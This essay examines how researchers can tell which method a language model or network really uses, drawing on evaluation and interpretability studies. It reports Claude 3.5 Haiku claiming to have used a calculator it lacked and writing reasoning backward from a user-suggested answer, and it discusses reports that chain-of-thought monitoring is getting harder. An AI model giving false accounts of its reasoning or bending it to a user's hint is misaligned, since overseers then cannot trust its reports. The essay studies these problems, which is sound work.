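Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of both kinds in Haiku. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity showed that it did find it by taking the square root of 64. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always worked out that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer.

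Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one version, it said it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but their method could have missed one. In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku worked backward from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but its written reasoning gave 0.8 as the cosine and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The true cosine is about 0.76, or 0.92 if the number is in degrees.

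When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model consistently produced reasoning that led to the new one. This is good evidence for these prompts, though the researchers chose them with a guess about what they would find. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

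The cosine example also shows why editing the written steps is not a sufficient test. If someone had changed Haiku's 0.8 to 0.6, it might well have multiplied by 5 and answered 3. This would have shown that the last step depends on the written text, but a reader would still have been wrong about where the 0.8 came from, which became clear only when the user's suggestion was changed.

Many studies of written reasoning test whether models mention everything important that influenced them. Plunkett and colleagues point out that this measures what models volunteer, not what they can report. A model that leaves out a hint may have been able to describe the hint's effect if asked.

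Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing out steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring to get harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. When a model solves a problem without writing out any steps, it can only describe its method afterwards, as Haiku did.

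## What does a high test score show about method?

Most claims about what language models can do come from test scores, because most users will never trace a model's computations and the model's own account of its method is unreliable. A high score is almost enough by itself to show that a model can do the tasks on the test. Inferring a general ability or a particular method from the score requires a further assumption, which may hold for people but fail for machines.

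### From exam questions to an ability

Suppose an examiner picks 1,000 questions at random from a much larger pool, and a model answers 950 of them correctly. The model should then get about 95% of the whole pool right, give or take a point or two. This estimate holds whatever method the model uses, even if it looks up most of the answers in a table. The estimate doesn't extend to questions from outside the pool.

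A person who passes an economics exam can usually apply the ideas to cases that no exam has covered. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can infer this from the exam because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

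To make this exact, let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of strings, S, for which this is true:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

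A person who passes the keystone must have the right interpretation, but a model might pass with a wrong one. Its interpretation could lie outside H, agreeing with f* on every string in S but differing from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They conclude that human exams are valid for models if models can misunderstand only in the ways people do. A weaker condition is enough, namely that none of a model's possible misunderstandings would pass the keystone.

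Even a model that was right about every string could have used any of many methods, just as there are several ways to add correctly. Inferring which method it used therefore requires the further assumption that the other methods would have failed somewhere on the test.

### Word overlap in place of meaning

That assumption was false for tests of natural language inference in the 2010s. In these tests, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom. It could also get it right by assuming that a sentence entails anything made from its own words, but then it would wrongly say that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

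A system using the word-overlap rule answers that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched for cases where this rule applies in the training data of MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second. The rule was right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the first sentence only, and a system could handle those with a second crude rule. Test questions from the same source would contain a similar mix, so a system that ignored meaning could still do well on them.

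McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. Some pairs test narrower versions of the rule, such as the assumption that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it, by which "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

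The researchers tested four systems that scored well on MNLI's own test, including BERT, then one of the best language networks. All four were nearly always right when the overlap rule was right. When the rule was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. These low scores are better evidence about method than scores near 50% would have been, because a system that is wrong nearly every time must be relying on something that consistently points to the wrong answer.

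One of the four systems had no access to word order, so it could not have worked out who paid whom. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, yet other research had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form. It apparently had the information but didn't use it here, because its training pairs rarely required it. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe. These systems are long out of date, and their results on HANS are not direct evidence about current models.

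### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether newer models break the assumption behind human exams. They chose definitions as the exam questions because people who can define a haiku can generally recognise one. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts they defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't qualify. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that they didn't.

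The reported failure rates were 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The judging questions were yes-or-no, and the researchers doubled the error rate on them so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong. The writing and editing figures are ordinary error rates.

A model might fail in this way because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea of it. To find out which, the researchers had models produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked them separately whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 still misused concepts roughly as often as the other models did.

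This argument assumes that people who can define a concept rarely make such mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues support that assumption with examples of failures that no informed person would make, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how often informed people fail. Many students can define Pareto optimality but struggle to construct a game that illustrates it, so part of the gap between defining a concept and applying it is probably due to the difficulty of the task, though this explains failures with rhymes less well.

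A definition may also be an unusually poor keystone for a language model. Definitions are stock text, like the description of column addition that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for a sum it had done by a different method. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgements about examples, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to newer models.

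### Right grid, wrong rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet intended ARC to measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". When a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, he called the result a genuine breakthrough.

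Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether models solve abstract grid puzzles using the rule the designers had in mind. They used 480 items from ConceptARC, a simpler set than the original ARC, in which each puzzle turns on a basic idea such as "inside and outside". They asked three models to give both the output grid and the rule that produced it. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. With Python available, o3 got 75.6% of the output grids right, compared with 73% for people, who saw the puzzles as pictures.

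About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong, or that fitted the demonstrations through a pattern the designers hadn't intended. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule produced the right answer, but recolouring the grid could break it without making the puzzle harder for a person.

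These percentages give only a rough comparison with people. People saw pictures rather than numeric colour codes, so they could not have sorted the codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take similar shortcuts. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. In the very unlikely case that all of those rules were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%.

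A model's stated rule can differ from the computation that produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined, but Haiku's explanation that it carried the one also agreed with its answer, even though it had added the numbers another way. The unintended rules are probably more trustworthy than Haiku's explanation, because a model that was only imitating a standard explanation would have been more likely to give the intended rule. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases, so a single score can average over several methods.

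Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only by luck. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. Yet every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model applied the rule perfectly whenever it had it, and failed every grid otherwise, the two figures would be much closer. If it instead had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The real result lies in between, so the models often have something that works across a puzzle's grids, but not reliably. The scores don't show whether the rule is slightly wrong or the model makes mistakes in applying it.

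Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity and found that puzzles involving the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar representations even when their rules were very different. The representations grouped puzzles more by operation than by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models form general categories of their own, which someone looking only for the designers' concepts might miss. As with probes, though, finding such a pattern doesn't by itself show that the model uses it to solve the puzzle.

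### Two X-ray networks

In the grid puzzles, the evidence about method came mostly from what the models wrote. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that produce no text and examined which parts of the input each network used. Redad Mehdi and colleagues published the study in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, and Radar Digital describes it in *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*.

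The networks estimated how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta. X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. These are called Bragg reflections. The two forms produce different patterns of them, and a physicist would estimate the proportions by comparing the strengths of the reflections from each form.

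Two networks were first trained on ordinary photographs, and one was then also trained on simulated X-ray patterns. Both finished training on the same 250 real patterns and were highly accurate in conventional tests. But robustness tests and attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that only the network trained on simulated patterns relied on the Bragg reflections. The other used background texture and pixel noise.

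Noise can predict an alloy's composition if the two happen to be correlated in the data, for instance because samples rich in one form were measured on a different day. Test images from the same measurements would contain the same correlation, so the test would not expose it. Simulated patterns probably helped because they link the composition to the reflections without the quirks of a particular instrument. In *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used a simulator to generate patterns for this alloy.

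A network can also rely on the right part of its input and still give a wrong answer. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (2026) describes a network that classifies crystals by their symmetry. The reflections supplied about half of the evidence for one correct, confident answer and 69% of the evidence for one mistaken answer. In the mistaken case, the network relied on a crowded part of the pattern, where the reflections of different low-symmetry crystals overlap. These are single examples, but they show why a map of the input regions a network relies on is only partial evidence of its method.

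### The collapse on long puzzles

Researchers have argued most publicly about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested such models on puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved short versions, but beyond a certain length they showed what the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got longer. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

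A general procedure for five discs also works for ten, so the collapse seemed to show that the models had no such procedure. Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the test had measured other things. One of the puzzles asks how pairs of people can cross a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Apple's team had included such cases and counted them as failures. The critics also noted that the models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table shows how many tokens this requires if each move takes ten, and how often a solver would finish without error if it followed the right procedure but made a mistake once in 200 moves.

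| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The unsolvable puzzles should not count. The output limit of about 64,000 tokens is a good explanation for the failures at 15 discs. But the models were already failing at ten discs, where a solution would have fitted comfortably within the limit. Occasional slips could explain the failures at ten discs, as the last column shows. Marking only complete solutions as correct makes a small, steady error rate look like a sudden loss of ability, and a patient person working by hand would show the same kind of curve.

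Slips don't explain everything in Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong within about five moves on a solvable river crossing that needed only 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and Apple's team suspected that the models had seen far fewer examples of the river puzzle. Familiarity also weakens the critics' reply that models could write a short program to solve 15 discs, since anyone who remembers the standard program can do the same. It is therefore uncertain how general the models' procedures were, but the collapse is poor evidence that they had none.

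### Solving open problems

The month after Apple's paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt.

An open problem has no known solution, so the model can't have memorised one, and a single false step can ruin a proof. These results therefore show that reasoning models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, and that they can sustain a long argument. A general inability to reason in many steps doesn't explain what went wrong with the Tower of Hanoi.

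It is much less clear how the model found its proof. It may have combined known techniques in a way nobody had tried, worked through many dead ends in its chain of thought, or had something like a mathematician's insight. A model that solves a problem in one attempt may still have searched at length within that attempt. A famous success also doesn't show how often models succeed, because few people report the open problems on which models made no progress.

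The proof is valid or invalid however the model found it, and mathematicians can check it line by line. How a system works matters more for an X-ray network, because its users want to rely on its next thousand answers without checking each one.

### Failing a test despite having the ability

Low scores can also mislead. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate ability from performance, because either side may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, researchers had made images that looked like static to people but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. People seemed unable to recognise these objects, but they could answer "static", whereas the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose between labels, they picked the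 network's label more often than chance would predict.

Beger and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave their models the grid puzzles as pictures. With Python available, Gemini produced the right grid for only 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. For o3 the figures were 29.2% and 40%, and for Claude 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could not draw the answer even when they had understood the rule. Marking only the grids would have badly underestimated how often Gemini found the intended rule, whereas in the numerical version it led to an overestimate.

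The low score is accurate for a user who needs correct grids from pictures, because a model that understands the rule but draws the wrong grid is no use to them. It is misleading when someone uses it to conclude that the model doesn't understand the rule, or that a better image reader wouldn't help. Access to Python raised o3's score on the pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software to read them.

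### What evaluators can claim

A test score measures how often a system is right on inputs like those in the test, in the same format and under the same limits. That is often enough for a buyer who will use the system on similar inputs. To claim a broader ability, an evaluator has to vary the inputs as they will vary in use, as Mancoridis and colleagues did by asking models to apply concepts they had defined. An evaluator who claims that the system uses a particular method has to name the likely alternatives and show that they would have scored differently. High scores on MNLI, for example, could not support a claim that the best systems understood sentence structure, because relying on word overlap would have produced many of the same correct answers.

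The method matters most when conditions change. If a laboratory replaced its X-ray detector, the background texture and noise would probably change while the alloy's reflections stayed at the same angles. The network that relied on noise could fail immediately, while the one that relied on reflections would have a good chance of still working. Their similar scores on the old detector do not reveal this difference, just as KataGo's superhuman record did not reveal that it would misjudge large rings of stones. A tester who knows the better network's method also knows where to look for failures, such as in samples whose reflections are faint or overlap.

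## Why can interpretability methods confirm the wrong algorithm?

Researchers can rarely tell from a test score how a network works, so they look inside it. But each of their tools can give a positive result for an algorithm the network doesn't use, and the reason differs from tool to tool.

### Information that nothing reads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that returns its input, a number x. Its three hidden units have activities x, 0 and x. The output is unit 3's activity plus twice unit 2's, and unit 1 is not connected to it. Because unit 2 is always 0, the whole signal runs through unit 3. A probe trained on unit 1 would read x perfectly, even though removing that unit would not change any output.

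Large networks also carry a lot of information that they may not use, partly because the input already contains it. Barez and colleagues note that the many probe results researchers gathered between 2016 and 2019 still need careful interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats one such experiment, in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activity on their names. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates using only the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. When the researchers gave the layers random weights, the probe still accounted for about 38% at the last layer, even though random layers can't be using geography for anything. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, so the model does learn to represent space. But comparing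 the probe only with guessing would greatly overstate what those layers add.

A flexible enough probe can compute the carry itself. If it has access to the last digits, 6 and 9, it can learn to output "carry" whether or not the network ever computes one.

### The car-and-cat neuron

Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most, but many different rules could rank the same inputs highest.

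In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually explained such neurons by saying that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples, including some that Cammarata helped publish. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

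If that is right, "cats and cars" accurately described the pictures but not the rule. The two labels predict different responses to a picture of a V-shaped neckline. Another unit in the same network correlates best with cats but seems to detect whiskers that point left.

Cammarata describes a similar mistake with a language model. A neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated functions as well, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The labelling tool missed this because it used only the text before each word. Makelov and colleagues mention 2021 work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showing that a neuron's top examples can also suggest conflicting labels in different datasets.

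The essay generalizes well beyond this one neuron. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neurons have one main function if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. The news summary reports several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the workings of top models is understood by anyone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether such techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

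Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that some readers have taken it too far. Most of the objections concern the large claim and don't dispute the V shape. But "V shape" is also a label, and like the old one, it should be checked by testing whether the neuron responds to V shapes in pictures with no cat or car.

### Circuits that work on average

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on average over a set of prompts. Suppose a circuit for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 matches the model on every sum except those where a carry from the units causes a second carry, as in 57 + 46. Only 450 of the 10,000 sums are like this, so the circuit would match the model on the other 95.5%. Someone who checked 50 random sums would find about two failures on average, which they could mistake for noise, and would find none about one time in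 ten.

The standard way of finding circuits makes such gaps more likely. If a component is active only on rare sums, its average activity is close to its idle level. Replacing it with that average changes almost nothing on most prompts, so the researcher leaves it out of the circuit. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network is a similar case. A researcher who knew only that it was 91% accurate with three circles could not have told that particular sums needed the discarded ones.

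A description of a circuit can also be right for one model and wrong for another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model applies to others. Trott compared four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points, and looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads developed at about the same stage of training in every model, but their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

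### Simplified copies

A network's activity involves thousands of numbers, so researchers often study a simplified version. One common method keeps only the principal components, which are the directions along which the activity varies most.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing computer code, then compared each network with a simplified version of it. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on inputs like those in training than on inputs that required extending the rules to new cases. A simplified version sometimes failed on new cases that the original handled. It also sometimes did better than the original, and a researcher who had studied only the simplified version would then have credited the original with a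 more general algorithm than it has.

Simplifying a network's representations can fail because the amount of variation a component explains is a poor guide to its importance. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

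### Interventions that open a new path

Interventions are supposed to solve the problem with probes, because changing something the network doesn't use should have no effect. The three-unit network shows how this reasoning can fail.

When the network runs on the number 1, the activities of units 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 1, and when it runs on 5 they are 5, 0 and 5. Copying unit 3's activity from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. You could instead patch the *sum* of units 1 and 2, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so it has to rise by 4. Activation patching along a direction like this spreads the change equally over the two units, so the three activities become 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is again 5.

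The patch works perfectly, even though nothing uses unit 1's value and unit 2 is always zero in normal use. The patch takes information about the new input from unit 1 and uses unit 2 to change the output, which activates a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave something to", where the right next word is "Mary". An automatic search found a direction in the neurons of layer 8 that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching that direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching all the neurons in the layer slightly strengthened the preference, which is odd if the layer normally passes this information on. The layer has 3,072 neurons but sends only 768 numbers onwards,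 so at least three quarters of its dimensions affect nothing later. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. For comparison, they also found a direction in the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching this second direction reversed the model's preference, and most of the effect remained after the same operation.

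Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to unit 3 of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues themselves treat as the true path. Removing the part that the output doesn't depend on left only a fifth of the effect, so patching 5 into a run on 1 gave 1.8. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation. They also noted that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference, because several components often share one signal and no single one may be strong enough to change the answer. If such pathways exist in real models, Wu and colleagues would regard them as interesting facts about the network, not illusions.

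Their reply shows that removing the unread part isn't a decisive test, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer failed to do what patching one direction in it did. That result is the better reason to doubt that GPT-2 normally uses this path. Whether it does matters to someone who wants to know the model's algorithm, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a similar distinction between pushing activity outside its natural range harmlessly and doing so in a way that activates hidden pathways, which undermines claims about how the network normally works.

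### Several explanations that all pass

Even if every measurement is accurate, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a circuit that takes an input of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

To test whether A alone explains the behaviour, a researcher sets B to zero. The output is still always right. The same happens if the researcher sets A to zero and keeps B. Each node alone therefore scores perfectly as a circuit, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. Both explanations are incomplete, since the network uses both nodes. Forcing a node to 1 while the input is 0 exposes this:

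| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the right intervention is easy in a network with two nodes. But in a large network, backup paths may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them.

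Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how severe the problem can be in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, for example as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit in it.

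"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports finding 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The paper also describes the reverse approach, which starts with two algorithms and searches the network for places that behaved like their intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

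These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves room for many interpretations. But the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

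More encouragingly, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model must fit a huge number of tasks into its weights, so it may be more constrained than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

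### Matching any algorithm to any network

Many researchers test whether a network uses an algorithm by matching each of the algorithm's intermediate quantities to some part of the network's activity. They then swap that activity between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that match the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this approach and stresses that interpretability must avoid "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's workings.

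The method needs a map that translates activity into the algorithm's quantities and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task will match any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer
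- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output
- the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order

The reason is roughly that if every input produces a distinct pattern of activity, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the pattern, compute what the algorithm would compute, and supply whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. The match is then perfect because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

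Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the task with two names and an algorithm that first records the order in which the names are repeated. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model they tested, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

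Linear maps, which can rotate the activity but not bend it, followed the model's real ability much more closely. A rotation can compute very little, so a quantity it finds probably already exists in the network in a simple form. But a linear map will miss a quantity that the network doesn't store in a flat subspace, such as along a straight direction, and the researcher may then reject the right algorithm. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so using only linear maps doesn't fully prevent researchers from confirming the wrong algorithm.

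The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data, so fresh inputs can expose at least some false matches. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could use limited data to learn one that also works on new cases.

### The dead salmon and the microprocessor

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many spots without allowing for the number that would look active by chance.

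*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It cites cases involving probes, circuits, causal abstraction and automatically extracted features, all from networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests would have fixed the salmon study, but it doesn't fix most of these cases, because their results are better than chance even though they don't depend on anything the network has learned.

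The paper's basic remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If b of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, just under 0.05. The researchers applied this test to BERT, the older language network that did badly on HANS, using 100 randomised copies. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer of the trained network, but the results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words.

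The paper calls this test a low bar because passing it shows that training made a difference, but not which algorithm the network learned. It also recommends that researchers state which explanations they considered and how uncertain they are, and report every explanation that fits instead of picking one. For the circuit with two nodes, a researcher who had only removed nodes should report that either path is sufficient.

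In their 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood completely, the chip used in an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but not how the chip processes information.

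Comparing the chip with randomised copies would not have prevented that mistake. A chip with scrambled wiring can't run games, so the transistors' effects would have easily passed the test. The effects were real, but the mistake was to describe them in terms of games when the chip works through much smaller operations.

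## Which tests separate an idealised algorithm from a heuristic?

Disabling certain transistors in the Atari chip would have stopped *Donkey Kong* whether they formed a special *Donkey Kong* mechanism or a general part that only this game happened to need. To find out which algorithm a system uses, a researcher needs a test on which the rival accounts predict different results. A workable procedure has four steps:

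1. Write down at least two algorithms in enough detail to run them by hand, including how each one would go wrong.
2. Find inputs on which they give different outputs, or on which they respond differently when someone changes an intermediate quantity.
3. Record what each algorithm predicts.
4. Run the test, drop the algorithms that predicted wrongly, and repeat until no available test separates those that remain.

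*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the second step matters. Suppose all the doctors in a translation model's training text are men, and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine *el* in Spanish might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Sentences like those in the training text can't distinguish the two possibilities, but a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor could.

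Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues automated the procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Their program keeps a list of candidate models, finds an intervention for which two of them predict different results, tries it on the real system and removes the candidates whose predictions were wrong. In one experiment, networks read three-digit numbers printed in ink whose hue tracked the size of each digit. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The program needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to establish how a network would respond to every permitted intervention.

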